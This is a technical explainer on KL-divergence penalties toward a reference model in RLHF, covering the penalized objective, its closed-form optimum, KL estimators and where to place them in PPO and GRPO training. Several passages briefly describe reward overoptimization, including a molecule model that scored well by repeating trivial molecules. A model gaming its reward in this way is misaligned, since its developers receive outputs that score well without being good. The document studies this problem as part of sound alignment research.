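# KL penalties toward a reference language model in RLHF: how they are applied and what they do

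## What RLHF is and why it keeps the model near a reference

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its replies. Developers collect comparisons between replies, fit a second model that predicts which reply people will pick, and then adjust the language model until its replies score well under the second model. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way, and Anthropic, Meta and NVIDIA have used versions of it.

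The score only approximates what people want, so a language model pushed hard to raise it can end up producing high-scoring text that reads badly. To limit this, most RLHF recipes subtract a penalty from the score. The penalty grows as the trained model's probabilities move away from those of the reference model, a frozen earlier version of the same model. The usual measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951.

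### From web text to a reward

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Pretraining sets those probabilities by having the model predict enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web. The resulting model is good at continuing documents but not much use as an assistant. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 405B continuing a half-sentence that asks who was US president in 2006. The model supplies George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar.

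Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The model still learns to predict the next token, but the data are now example replies to prompts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors to write example replies and fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts.

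Writing good replies is slow, and choosing between two of them is easier. So the contractors also ranked sets of four to nine replies to the same prompt, over 33,000 prompts, and each ranking breaks down into pairs. The reward model turns these choices into a number. It is a language model with its final layer replaced, so that it takes a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$ and outputs a single score $r(x,y)$. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

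$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores mean a coin flip, a gap of 1 means that people should pick the higher-scoring reply about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}}))$ averaged over the pairs. Only gaps matter here. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero.

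In a cross-validation test, InstructGPT-style reward models predicted the choices of labelers from their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of held-out labelers 69.6% of the time. This is about as accurate as one could hope for, since the labelers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. But most of the comparisons involved replies from the supervised models, so these figures measure accuracy on roughly the kind of text that the fine-tuned model already produces. They are little evidence of accuracy on other kinds of text.

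That gap matters in the last stage, reinforcement learning. The language model, now called the policy (a rule that gives each possible reply a probability), generates a complete reply to a prompt, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then changes the policy in small steps, raising the probability of replies that scored better than expected. No person needs to read the replies, so this loop can run for a long time on very little human input. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained policies on two million sampled replies, using reward models that in some tasks were trained on only 5,000 human choices.

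### Measuring how far the policy has moved

Suppose that a prompt has only two possible replies, a plain answer and a row of exclamation marks. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. After some training, the policy gives each of them 0.5. To get the KL divergence, take the logarithm of the policy's probability over the reference's for each reply, then average these using the policy's own probabilities as weights:

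$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.99} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.01} \approx 0.5(-0.68) + 0.5(3.91) \approx 1.61$$

The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is the natural one. With more replies the sum just gets longer:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference. Individual terms can be negative, as the term for the plain answer is, but the total cannot. It is zero only when the two models give every reply the same probability. A real model has too many possible replies to sum over, so developers estimate the total from samples.

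The order of the two models matters. For the same pair of models, weighting the average by the reference's probabilities and inverting the ratio gives 0.64 nats rather than 1.61. Machine-learning researchers call the version weighted by the policy the *reverse* KL and the other the *forward* KL. RLHF penalties use the reverse KL, which becomes very large when the policy often produces something the reference would almost never produce, but stays small when the policy merely stops producing something. If the reference splits its probability evenly between two good answers and the policy drops one of them completely, the reverse KL is $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats, while the forward KL is infinite.

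People in the field do say "KL distance", but Lambert, in *Regularization*, a chapter of the same textbook, points out that the term is loose. A true distance is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. KL has neither property. In the two-reply example, if the policy's probability of exclamation marks rises from 0.01 to 0.1 and then from 0.1 to 0.5, the KL from the start of each stage to its end is 0.14 nats for the first and 0.51 for the second. These add up to about 0.65 nats, but the KL measured directly from 0.01 to 0.5 is 1.61. Anyone who replaces the reference model partway through training and adds up the KL from each stage can therefore badly underestimate how far the policy has moved from where it began.

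### The penalized objective

Put the two pieces together, and the policy that RLHF looks for is the one that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

that is, expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL, averaged over prompts. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of each nat, and a larger $\beta$ holds the policy closer to the reference.

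It really is a price, and not a wall. Say that a flaw in the reward model gives the exclamation marks a score of 2 and the plain answer 0. A policy that stays at the reference earns 0.02 on average and pays nothing. The fifty-fifty policy earns 1 and pays $1.61\beta$. With $\beta = 1$ it nets −0.61, so moving that far is a bad deal. With $\beta = 0.1$ it nets 0.84, and training will happily make the move. (The objective has an exact solution, the reference with each reply's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled.)

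Readable text is one of three things researchers have hoped to get from this penalty. Ziegler and colleagues had labelers compare short continuations of book excerpts for positive sentiment or vivid description, and relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic, so the penalty was part of how those tasks were defined. Their samples from training without it are gibberish.

Another is variety. The negative of the KL splits into two parts:

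$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The first part, $H(\pi)$, is the entropy of the policy, which is large when the policy spreads its probability over many replies. The second part rewards replies to which the reference assigns high probability. Because of the first part, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes the penalty as an entropy bonus that discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output. This is algebraically correct, but the penalty protects against collapse less than the description suggests. As the $\ln 2$ example shows, dropping half of the reference's good answers raises the KL divergence by at most 0.69 nats, and a modest gain in reward can outweigh the resulting penalty.

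The last reason to keep the policy near the reference is that the reward model's scores are most trustworthy on text like the text that people compared, much of which came from the reference model or something close to it. Staying nearby should therefore keep the scores reliable. Ouyang and colleagues give this as their reason for the penalty, which they use to limit overoptimization, where true quality falls while the reward model's score keeps rising. Another remedy, which Ziegler and colleagues tried, is to keep asking people to compare the policy's newest outputs and retrain the reward model as the policy changes. On summaries of Reddit posts, labelers preferred the policy trained with fresh comparisons 71% of the time over one whose reward model was trained only on the original model's samples. On the simpler style tasks, fresh comparisons made no real difference.

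The KL depends only on probabilities, which complicates all three hopes. If the reference gives a brilliant answer 1% of the time, a policy that raises its probability to 50% has a KL of 1.61 nats, the same as in the exclamation mark example. The penalty therefore discourages good changes as well as bad ones.

### What the reference model is

The reference is usually the model produced by supervised fine-tuning, not the raw pretrained model, so the penalty keeps the policy close to that model rather than to human text in general. Stiennon et al. and Ouyang et al. both made this choice. Lambert describes it as the most common one and adds that an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning is sometimes used instead.

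The penalty therefore ties the policy to human writing only indirectly. The pretrained model imperfectly imitates web text, and fine-tuning then shifts it toward a much narrower set of examples. For InstructGPT, a few dozen contractors wrote those examples following written instructions, and they were not representative of people in general. More recent recipes are further removed from human writing. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, fine-tunes on about a million examples that, according to Lambert, are mostly synthetic and come from models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. A penalty toward a model trained on that mixture keeps the policy near an imitation of other language models, which had themselves been post-trained.

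The reference model that Ziegler and colleagues used in 2019 already produced narrower and tidier text than the data it was trained on. They started from a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 and, for the style tasks, first fine-tuned it on a collection of books. They also lowered its sampling temperature, which makes likely tokens even likelier, and built that change into the reference.

### Where the penalty came from

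In the 2000s, control theorists used the name KL control for the idea of earning reward while being penalized for departures from a prior policy. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied the idea to pretrained sequence models. (The paper's experiments are on melodies and molecules, although Lambert's chapter says the first use was on dialogue agents.) They trained a small recurrent network on melodies from 30,000 songs, froze a copy, and then used reinforcement learning to make the network follow rules of music theory. Their objective divides the reward by a constant $c$ and subtracts the KL, which is the modern formula with $c$ in the role of $\beta$.

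Jaques and colleagues already distrusted their reward. They considered their rules an incomplete description of good music and wanted the network to keep what it had learned from real songs. The method mostly worked. Excessively repeated notes fell from 63% of the total to almost none, and listeners preferred the new melodies to the original network's. A comparison network trained on the rules alone drifted so far that the frozen copy gave its notes about the same probability as random picks from the 38 options. In the molecule experiment, though, a model learned to score well by repeating a trivial molecule or stringing carbon atoms together, and Jaques and colleagues changed the reward to stop this rather than relying on the KL term.

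Ziegler and colleagues then combined the penalty with a large pretrained language model and a reward model fitted to human choices. Stiennon and colleagues used the same combination at a larger scale to summarize Reddit posts. Their 1.3-billion-parameter policy beat the human-written summaries in 61% of comparisons, while a supervised model ten times its size did so in 43%. The reference model had been trained on those human-written summaries, so the policy had to move away from it to do better, and the penalty was meant to limit how far it moved.

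OpenAI applied the recipe to general instructions in 2022 with InstructGPT, and labelers preferred its 1.3-billion-parameter version to the original GPT-3, which is over a hundred times larger. Later that year, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it trained by the same methods with small changes in how it collected the data. Most RLHF implementations in 2026 still include the penalty toward a reference model, though Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* that many recipes that reward automatically checkable answers now omit it.

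## What the penalized objective asks the model to become

For any prompt, exactly one policy maximizes expected reward minus β times the KL, and a short formula gives it. Take the reference's probability for each reply, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale so that the results add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

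Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, calls $\pi^*$ the reward-tilted reference. It is the target that the objective sets for training, whether or not training ever gets there. (The same formula is the starting point of *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a method that does without a separate reward model.)

### Deriving the target

Fix one prompt and leave $x$ out of the notation. As a single sum, the objective is

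$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Now take $-\beta$ outside the sum. The reward turns into $-r(y)/\beta$, which is the same thing as $-\ln e^{r(y)/\beta}$, so it can move inside the other logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

This is almost a KL divergence. The only trouble is that the denominators add up to $Z$ instead of 1. But each denominator equals $Z\,\pi^*(y)$, so the $Z$ comes out as a constant:

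$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the KL reaches its minimum of zero only when the policy equals $\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy, and its score is $\beta \ln Z$. Maximizing the penalized reward is therefore the same as minimizing the reverse KL to $\pi^*$.

The KL in the last equation runs from policy to target and would be zero if training finished perfectly. It is easy to confuse with the KL in the penalty, which runs from policy to reference and is zero when training starts. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) uses the equation to measure how much a policy can still improve, since its score falls short of the best possible score by exactly β times its KL to the target.

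Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the same formula with calculus. Setting the derivatives to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to 1, shows that the penalty-adjusted reward $r(y) - \beta \ln(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ must be the same for every reply. If one reply had a higher value than another, moving a little probability to it from the other would raise the objective, so the policy would not be optimal.

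### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible replies. The reference gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3. With β = 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 20.1, so the products are 0.60, 1.06 and 0.20. Dividing by their sum, $Z$ = 1.86, gives new probabilities of 0.32, 0.57 and 0.11. With β = 0.25, the exponents are four times as large, so the third multiplier is about 163,000 and the third reply gets nearly all the probability.

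| Policy | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Expected reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Target, β = 1 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| Target, β = 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 1.99 | 1.97 |
| Target, β = 0.25 | 0.0004 | 0.013 | 0.987 | 2.97 | 4.48 |
| Optimum with no penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.61 |

As a check on the derivation, the β = 1 target scores 0.89 − 0.27 = 0.62, which equals ln 1.86. The penalty-adjusted reward of each reply is also 0.62; for the third reply, it is 3 − ln(0.108/0.01).

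The most likely reply under the target changes twice as β falls. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that two replies are equally likely under the target when the gap in their rewards equals β times the gap in their log reference probabilities. In this example, the second reply overtakes the first at β ≈ 2.3, and the third overtakes the second at β ≈ 0.55. The paper also tests the formula on a toy policy that chooses among 100 tokens, with two high-reward regions. The formula predicted a switch at β ≈ 0.132, and the trained policy's preference switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

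So a modest change in β can turn a policy that mostly gives ordinary replies into one that nearly always gives a reply the reference almost never produced.

### Zeros, scales and missing penalties

A reply that the reference gives a probability of exactly zero stays at zero, because no multiplier can change it, and any policy that gave it some probability would have an infinite KL. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves a version of this for rewards that only mark an answer right or wrong. If the reference never answers a prompt correctly, then at any positive β the best policy for that prompt is the reference itself.

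This limit is less protective than it sounds. A language model's output layer gives every token a nonzero probability, so zeros arise mainly when developers cut off unlikely tokens during sampling. Very small probabilities can also grow enormously. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, a reward advantage of 0.1 over another reply multiplies a reply's odds relative to it by $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$. With that advantage over the reference model's most likely reply, a reply with a reference probability of $10^{-20}$ would become far more likely than it.

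Since β appears in the formula only as a divisor of the reward, multiplying every reward by $c$ has the same effect on the target as dividing β by $c$. Doubling the rewards in the example at β = 1 gives the β = 0.5 row. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the target, because it multiplies every product and $Z$ by the same factor. The effect of a given β therefore depends on the scale of the rewards. A reward model fitted to more consistent human choices tends to produce larger gaps between scores, so the same β restrains the policy less. Ziegler and colleagues fixed the scale by normalizing their reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on samples from the reference model.

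Replacing the reference partway through training also weakens the penalty without changing β. If training reaches the target and the target becomes the new reference, the next round multiplies by $e^{r/\beta}$ again. Zhang and Zhang show that $T$ such rounds at β reach the same target as one round at β/T. In the example, four rounds at β = 1 give the β = 0.25 row. The KLs of the four rounds add up to only 1.26 nats, while the KL between the final model and the original reference is 4.48 nats. In Zhang and Zhang's experiments on mathematics problems, replacing the reference raised the average score over five benchmarks from 32.96 to 46.58. Part of that gain may come from the weaker effective penalty.

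With no penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring reply. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) stresses that this would happen even with a perfect reward model and perfect exploration, because any probability on a lower-scoring reply lowers the average reward. If several replies tie for the top score, every way of dividing the probability among them is equally good without a penalty, but even a tiny penalty makes one division the best. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) shows that with right-or-wrong rewards, as β shrinks toward zero, the best policy approaches the reference model restricted to its correct answers, in their original proportions.

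### The reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues point out that the formula has the same form as Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule starts with a prior, the probabilities held before seeing some evidence. It multiplies each probability by how well that possibility accounts for the evidence, then rescales the results to get the posterior. In their reading, the reference is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the target is the posterior.

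The appendix of *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* makes this literal for β = 1. Suppose that no reward is above zero, and let $e^{r(y)}$ be the probability that reply $y$ passes some test, such as being inoffensive. The target is then the distribution of the reference's replies, given that they pass. To put the three-reply example in this form, subtract 3 from every reward, which leaves the target unchanged. The probabilities of passing become 0.05, 0.14 and 1. Drawing replies from the reference and keeping each with its probability of passing would give the proportions 0.32, 0.57 and 0.11, the same as the target. About one draw in 11 would be kept, or about one in 99 at β = 0.25. A policy trained all the way to the target would produce such replies on the first draw.

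Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that a person prefers one reply to another are $e$ raised to the difference in their rewards. At β = 1, the target's odds between two replies are therefore the reference's odds times these preference odds. At β = 0.25, the preference odds are raised to the fourth power, as though four people had independently made the same choice. With a low β, the reward model's output counts as much stronger evidence than one person's choice.

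On this reading, the penalty is an essential part of the objective rather than an addition for stability, because without it there is no prior to update. The reading also explains why penalized policies tend to stay fluent. Garbled text has a very low prior probability, so it needs a very high reward to become likely. Korbak and colleagues also value the reading because it separates choosing a target from reaching it. A policy may be bad because its target misrepresents what people want or because training never got near a good target, and these problems need different fixes. Other algorithms can pursue the same target, including some that filter the reference model's outputs without changing its weights.

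They go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They say that maximizing reward without a divergence to minimize ruins the model, whereas minimizing a divergence without reinforcement learning works well. Their examples suggest that the target matters more than the algorithm. But the equation that links the two views is an identity, so the mathematics alone gives no reason to prefer either.

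"Evidence" is also too strong a word for a reward model's score. A developer chooses β, which sets how strongly the score counts, whereas nobody chooses how strongly the data count in ordinary Bayesian inference. Fan is more careful and calls the update "generalized" Bayes with a "pseudo-likelihood". Even a correct update carries over the reward model's biases, so if the reward model gives higher scores to responses with exclamation marks, the posterior will make those responses more likely.

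Korbak and colleagues admit that their account gives little help in choosing settings such as β. They also say it doesn't explain why reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL during training, as Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022. The formula for the target partly explains this pattern. If rewards under the reference model follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the target raises the average reward by σ²/β at a KL of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ√(2·KL). But real rewards need not be normally distributed, and a policy in mid-training does not match the target for any β.

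### How close training gets

Nobody can compute the target for a real language model, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible reply. Ziegler and colleagues had their policies write continuations of only 24 tokens, but with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about $10^{113}$ possible continuations. The network may also be unable to represent the target exactly. Training adjusts the weights using a limited number of sampled replies, and Fan notes that PPO and similar algorithms use approximations of the objective that don't necessarily lead to its exact optimum.

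Ziegler and colleagues measured the shortfall in one simple case, using a 124-million-parameter model and a classifier that rewarded positive sentiment. To estimate the target's reward, they drew many continuations from the reference and weighted each by $e^{r/\beta}$. After their usual two million training samples, PPO earned clearly less reward than the target at the same KL. Much longer training closed most of the gap. They could not make the comparison at large KL values because the continuations that dominate the target almost never appear in samples from the reference.

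They also report that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs. There is only one target policy, with one KL, so at least some of those runs did not reach it.

Training departs most from the formula on rare replies. If one reply in a million scores 3, everything else scores 0, and β = 0.1, the target favours the rare reply by about ten million to one, but two million samples from the reference would contain it only about twice on average. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) analyses this problem for methods that learn from a fixed set of reference samples, which miss a reply of probability $p$ with probability $(1-p)^N$ after $N$ draws. In the three-reply example, 100 draws miss the third reply 37% of the time. When they do, the best score still within reach at β = 0.25 is 0.77, compared with a true optimum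 of 1.85. PPO keeps sampling from the policy as it changes, which helps once a good reply has appeared, but it also starts from the reference.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about speed. If the starting policy's replies all get similar rewards, the objective is nearly flat around it and training is slow, however accurate the reward model is. The time needed for a given gain in reward grows at least as fast as the variance of the rewards to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum time ten times longer. In the one-in-a-million case, the variance is only 0.000009. The proof assumes exact gradients and tiny steps, but experiments on models of up to 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

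Training can also produce a policy more concentrated than the target. GX-Chen and colleagues asked a 3-billion-parameter model to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both answers equally. Equal rewards give both answers the same multiplier, so the target keeps them in the reference's proportions at every β. All but one of the penalized runs nevertheless collapsed onto a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the reference already preferred, and the others settled on 2, even though the target favours 1 at every β.

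## Estimating the KL and putting it into training

There are far too many possible replies to sum over, so training code estimates the KL from the replies that the policy happens to write. The log ratio for a whole reply is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens:

$$\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t} \big[\ln \pi(y_t \mid c_t) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid c_t)\big]$$

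where $c_t$ is everything before token $t$, meaning the prompt and the reply so far. The policy writes a reply, the reference model runs over the same text, and the code adds up the differences in log probability. The average of this total over many replies is the KL. Small differences accumulate: 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over a thousand tokens.

### Schulman's three estimators

Schulman (2020), in the blog post *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three quantities that code can compute from a single sample. Let $\rho$ be the reference's probability for the sampled token divided by the policy's. Then

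$$k_1 = -\ln \rho, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\ln \rho)^2, \qquad k_3 = \rho - 1 - \ln \rho$$

Suppose the policy samples token A, which has probability 0.5 under the policy and 0.25 under the reference. Then $\rho$ = 0.5, so $k_1$ = 0.69, $k_2$ = ½(0.69)² = 0.24 and $k_3$ = 0.5 − 1 + 0.69 = 0.19. For token B, with probability 0.1 under the policy and 0.4 under the reference, $\rho$ = 4, so $k_1$ = −1.39, $k_2$ = 0.96 and $k_3$ = 4 − 1 − 1.39 = 1.61. We can check the averages by assigning the remaining probability to a third token, C.

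| | Token A | Token B | Token C | Average under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy probability | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | |
| Reference probability | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.35 | |
| $k_1$ | 0.69 | −1.39 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| $k_2$ | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| $k_3$ | 0.19 | 1.61 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

The expected value of $k_1$ is the KL by definition, but a single value is negative whenever the sampled token is more likely under the reference than under the policy. The average over a small batch can also be negative, although the true KL never is. $k_3$ adds $\rho - 1$ to $k_1$. This term has an expected value of zero because the reference's probabilities sum to 1, so $k_3$ has the same expected value as $k_1$. $k_3$ is also never negative, because $\ln \rho$ never exceeds $\rho - 1$. $k_2$ is never negative either, but its expected value differs slightly from the KL.

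Schulman tested all three estimators on pairs of normal distributions. With a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation of $k_1$ was 20 times the KL, compared with 1.42 times for $k_2$ and $k_3$, and $k_2$ was off by only 0.2% on average. With a true KL of 0.5, $k_2$ was off by 25% on average, while $k_3$ remained correct on average and was slightly less noisy than $k_1$. Schulman concluded that $k_3$ appeared to be strictly better than $k_2$, and $k_3$ became a popular choice.

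$k_3$'s advantage can disappear when the policy has moved far from the reference. The earlier example policy, which drops one of the reference's two equally likely answers, has a KL of 0.69 nats. Every answer it writes has $\rho$ = 0.5, so $k_3$ is 0.19 every time. A real policy would keep a tiny probability of the dropped answer, perhaps one in a million. $k_3$ would then be right on average, but only because that answer contributes about 500,000 in the rare samples where it appears.

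Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, make the same objection using a normal distribution five times narrower than the reference. The true KL was 1.13. In each of four batches of 10,000 samples, $k_1$ averaged 1.13, while the averages for $k_3$ ranged from 0.66 to 0.98 because its variance is infinite in this case. The problem is realistic because reinforcement learning often narrows a policy.

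### In the reward or in the loss

PPO-style RLHF puts the penalty in the reward. The code computes $k_1$ for each token, treats it as a fixed number, and subtracts β times that number from the reward. The algorithm then handles the penalty like any other part of the reward.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model, scores several replies to the same prompt and compares each with the group's average, so it doesn't need the separate network that PPO trains to predict scores. It also puts the penalty in the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. The code adds β times $k_3$ to the loss and differentiates through it. Liu and colleagues note that GRPO's developers justified this by citing Schulman's result that $k_3$ is unbiased, meaning right on average.

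But a penalty in the loss acts through its gradient, the direction in which a change to the weights raises it fastest, and an unbiased estimate can have a biased gradient. The weights affect the KL in two ways. They determine the log ratio of each reply, and they also determine how often the policy writes that reply. For any unbiased estimator $k$, the full gradient has a term for each:

$$\nabla \mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla k(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[k(y)\, \nabla \ln \pi(y)\big]$$

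Differentiating a sampled estimate gives only the first term, as Tang and Munos (2025) point out in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. Automatic differentiation cannot work back through the sampling, which has already finished. Putting the estimate in the reward gives only the second term.

For $k_1$ the first term is zero. The reference does not depend on the weights, so $\nabla k_1 = \nabla \ln \pi$, and

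$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla \ln \pi(y)\big] = \sum_y \pi(y)\frac{\nabla \pi(y)}{\pi(y)} = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

Putting $k_1$ in the reward gives the whole KL gradient, while putting it in the loss adds only noise, whatever the value of β. $k_2$ is a biased estimate of the KL, but it has the right gradient. Differentiating it gives $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})\,\nabla \ln \pi$, the same as $k_1$ gives in the reward. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, a 2026 paper, uses this to build a hybrid estimator with the value of $k_3$ and the gradient of $k_2$.

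The entries below are the average changes in the logits of the example's three tokens under each arrangement, for a gradient step of size 1 on the penalty alone with β = 1. A logit is the raw score that the network converts into a probability.

| Arrangement | Token A (too likely) | Token B (too rare) | Token C (slightly too likely) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in reward (correct) | −0.216 | +0.165 | +0.051 |
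| $k_1$ in loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $k_3$ in loss | −0.250 | +0.300 | −0.050 |
| $k_3$ in reward | +0.034 | −0.135 | +0.101 |

The $k_3$-in-loss row is the reference's probabilities minus the policy's, which is a gradient step on the forward KL, the version weighted by the reference. It still pulls the policy toward the reference, but with different strengths from the first row. The $k_3$-in-reward row is harmful here. Because $k_3$ is large and positive for token B, the reward heavily penalizes a token that the policy already writes too rarely, and training lowers its probability further. The two $k_3$ rows add up to the first row, so using $k_3$ in both places gives the correct gradient.

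The difference grows when the policy is far from the reference. Liu and colleagues compare the factors that multiply $\nabla \ln \pi$ for a sampled reply, which are $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for the correct gradient and $1 - \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ for $k_3$ in the loss. For the row of exclamation marks, whose probability rose from 0.01 to 0.5, the factors are 3.91 and 0.98, and the $k_3$ factor can never exceed 1. If a reply has fallen to a thousandth of its reference probability, the factors are −6.9 and −999, so with $k_3$ one rare sample can cause a huge update.

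Training with $k_3$ in the loss therefore has a different target from the reward-tilted reference. Tang and Munos give the optimum for a forward KL penalty as $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\lambda - r(y))$, where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the earlier example, three replies have reference probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 and rewards of 0, 1 and 3. At β = 1 the forward KL target is 0.20, 0.19 and 0.61, while the reverse KL target is 0.32, 0.57 and 0.11. At β = 0.25 the forward KL target keeps more probability on the ordinary replies than the reverse KL target does, with 0.05 rather than 0.0004 on the first.

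For replies longer than one token, $k_3$ in the loss acts like a forward KL at each position, but along text that the policy wrote, so it is not the forward KL between whole replies either. Tang and Munos stress a second fault, which affects any loss that treats tokens separately. A token with a small penalty of its own can lead into a passage where the two models disagree badly, and a per-token loss ignores that effect. A penalty in the reward includes it, as long as each token's update counts the penalties on later tokens. Likewise, $k_2$ in the loss matches $k_1$ in the reward only when the code treats the whole reply as a single choice.

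The strength of the penalty at a given β also depends on whether it is placed in the reward or the loss. GRPO usually divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation but does not rescale a penalty in the loss. If one reply in eight is correct and rewards are 0 or 1, the standard deviation is 0.33, so dividing by it triples the rewards relative to the penalty.

### What happens in training runs

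When the policy is close to the reference, the forward and reverse KL are nearly equal, so the choice between $k_3$ in the loss and the correct gradient may hardly matter. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, a set of competition problems, with β = 0.001. These two methods reached about the same reward at each KL. With $k_1$ in the loss, the policy moved further from the reference for the same reward.

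Tang and Munos then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing the KL between them, which started out large. Putting $k_3$ in the loss did little to lower the KL. The correct per-token gradient lowered it, and gradients that also counted the effect on later tokens lowered it faster.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) ran the fullest comparison in *A Comedy of Estimators*, testing $k_1$ and $k_3$ in each placement. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 MATH training problems. The reward was an automatic check of the final answer, and the reference was the starting model. They tested β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

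Training was stable with $k_1$ in the reward and also with $k_3$ in the loss, despite the latter's bias. With $k_3$ in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every β on both models, as one might expect of a penalty that can push the policy in the wrong direction. With $k_1$ in the loss, training was unstable for Llama at every β except 0.1. For Qwen it was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1, but the paper's text and figure caption are inconsistent about 0.1. The stable runs with $k_1$ in the loss performed much like runs without a penalty, which is consistent with the penalty's gradient being zero on average.

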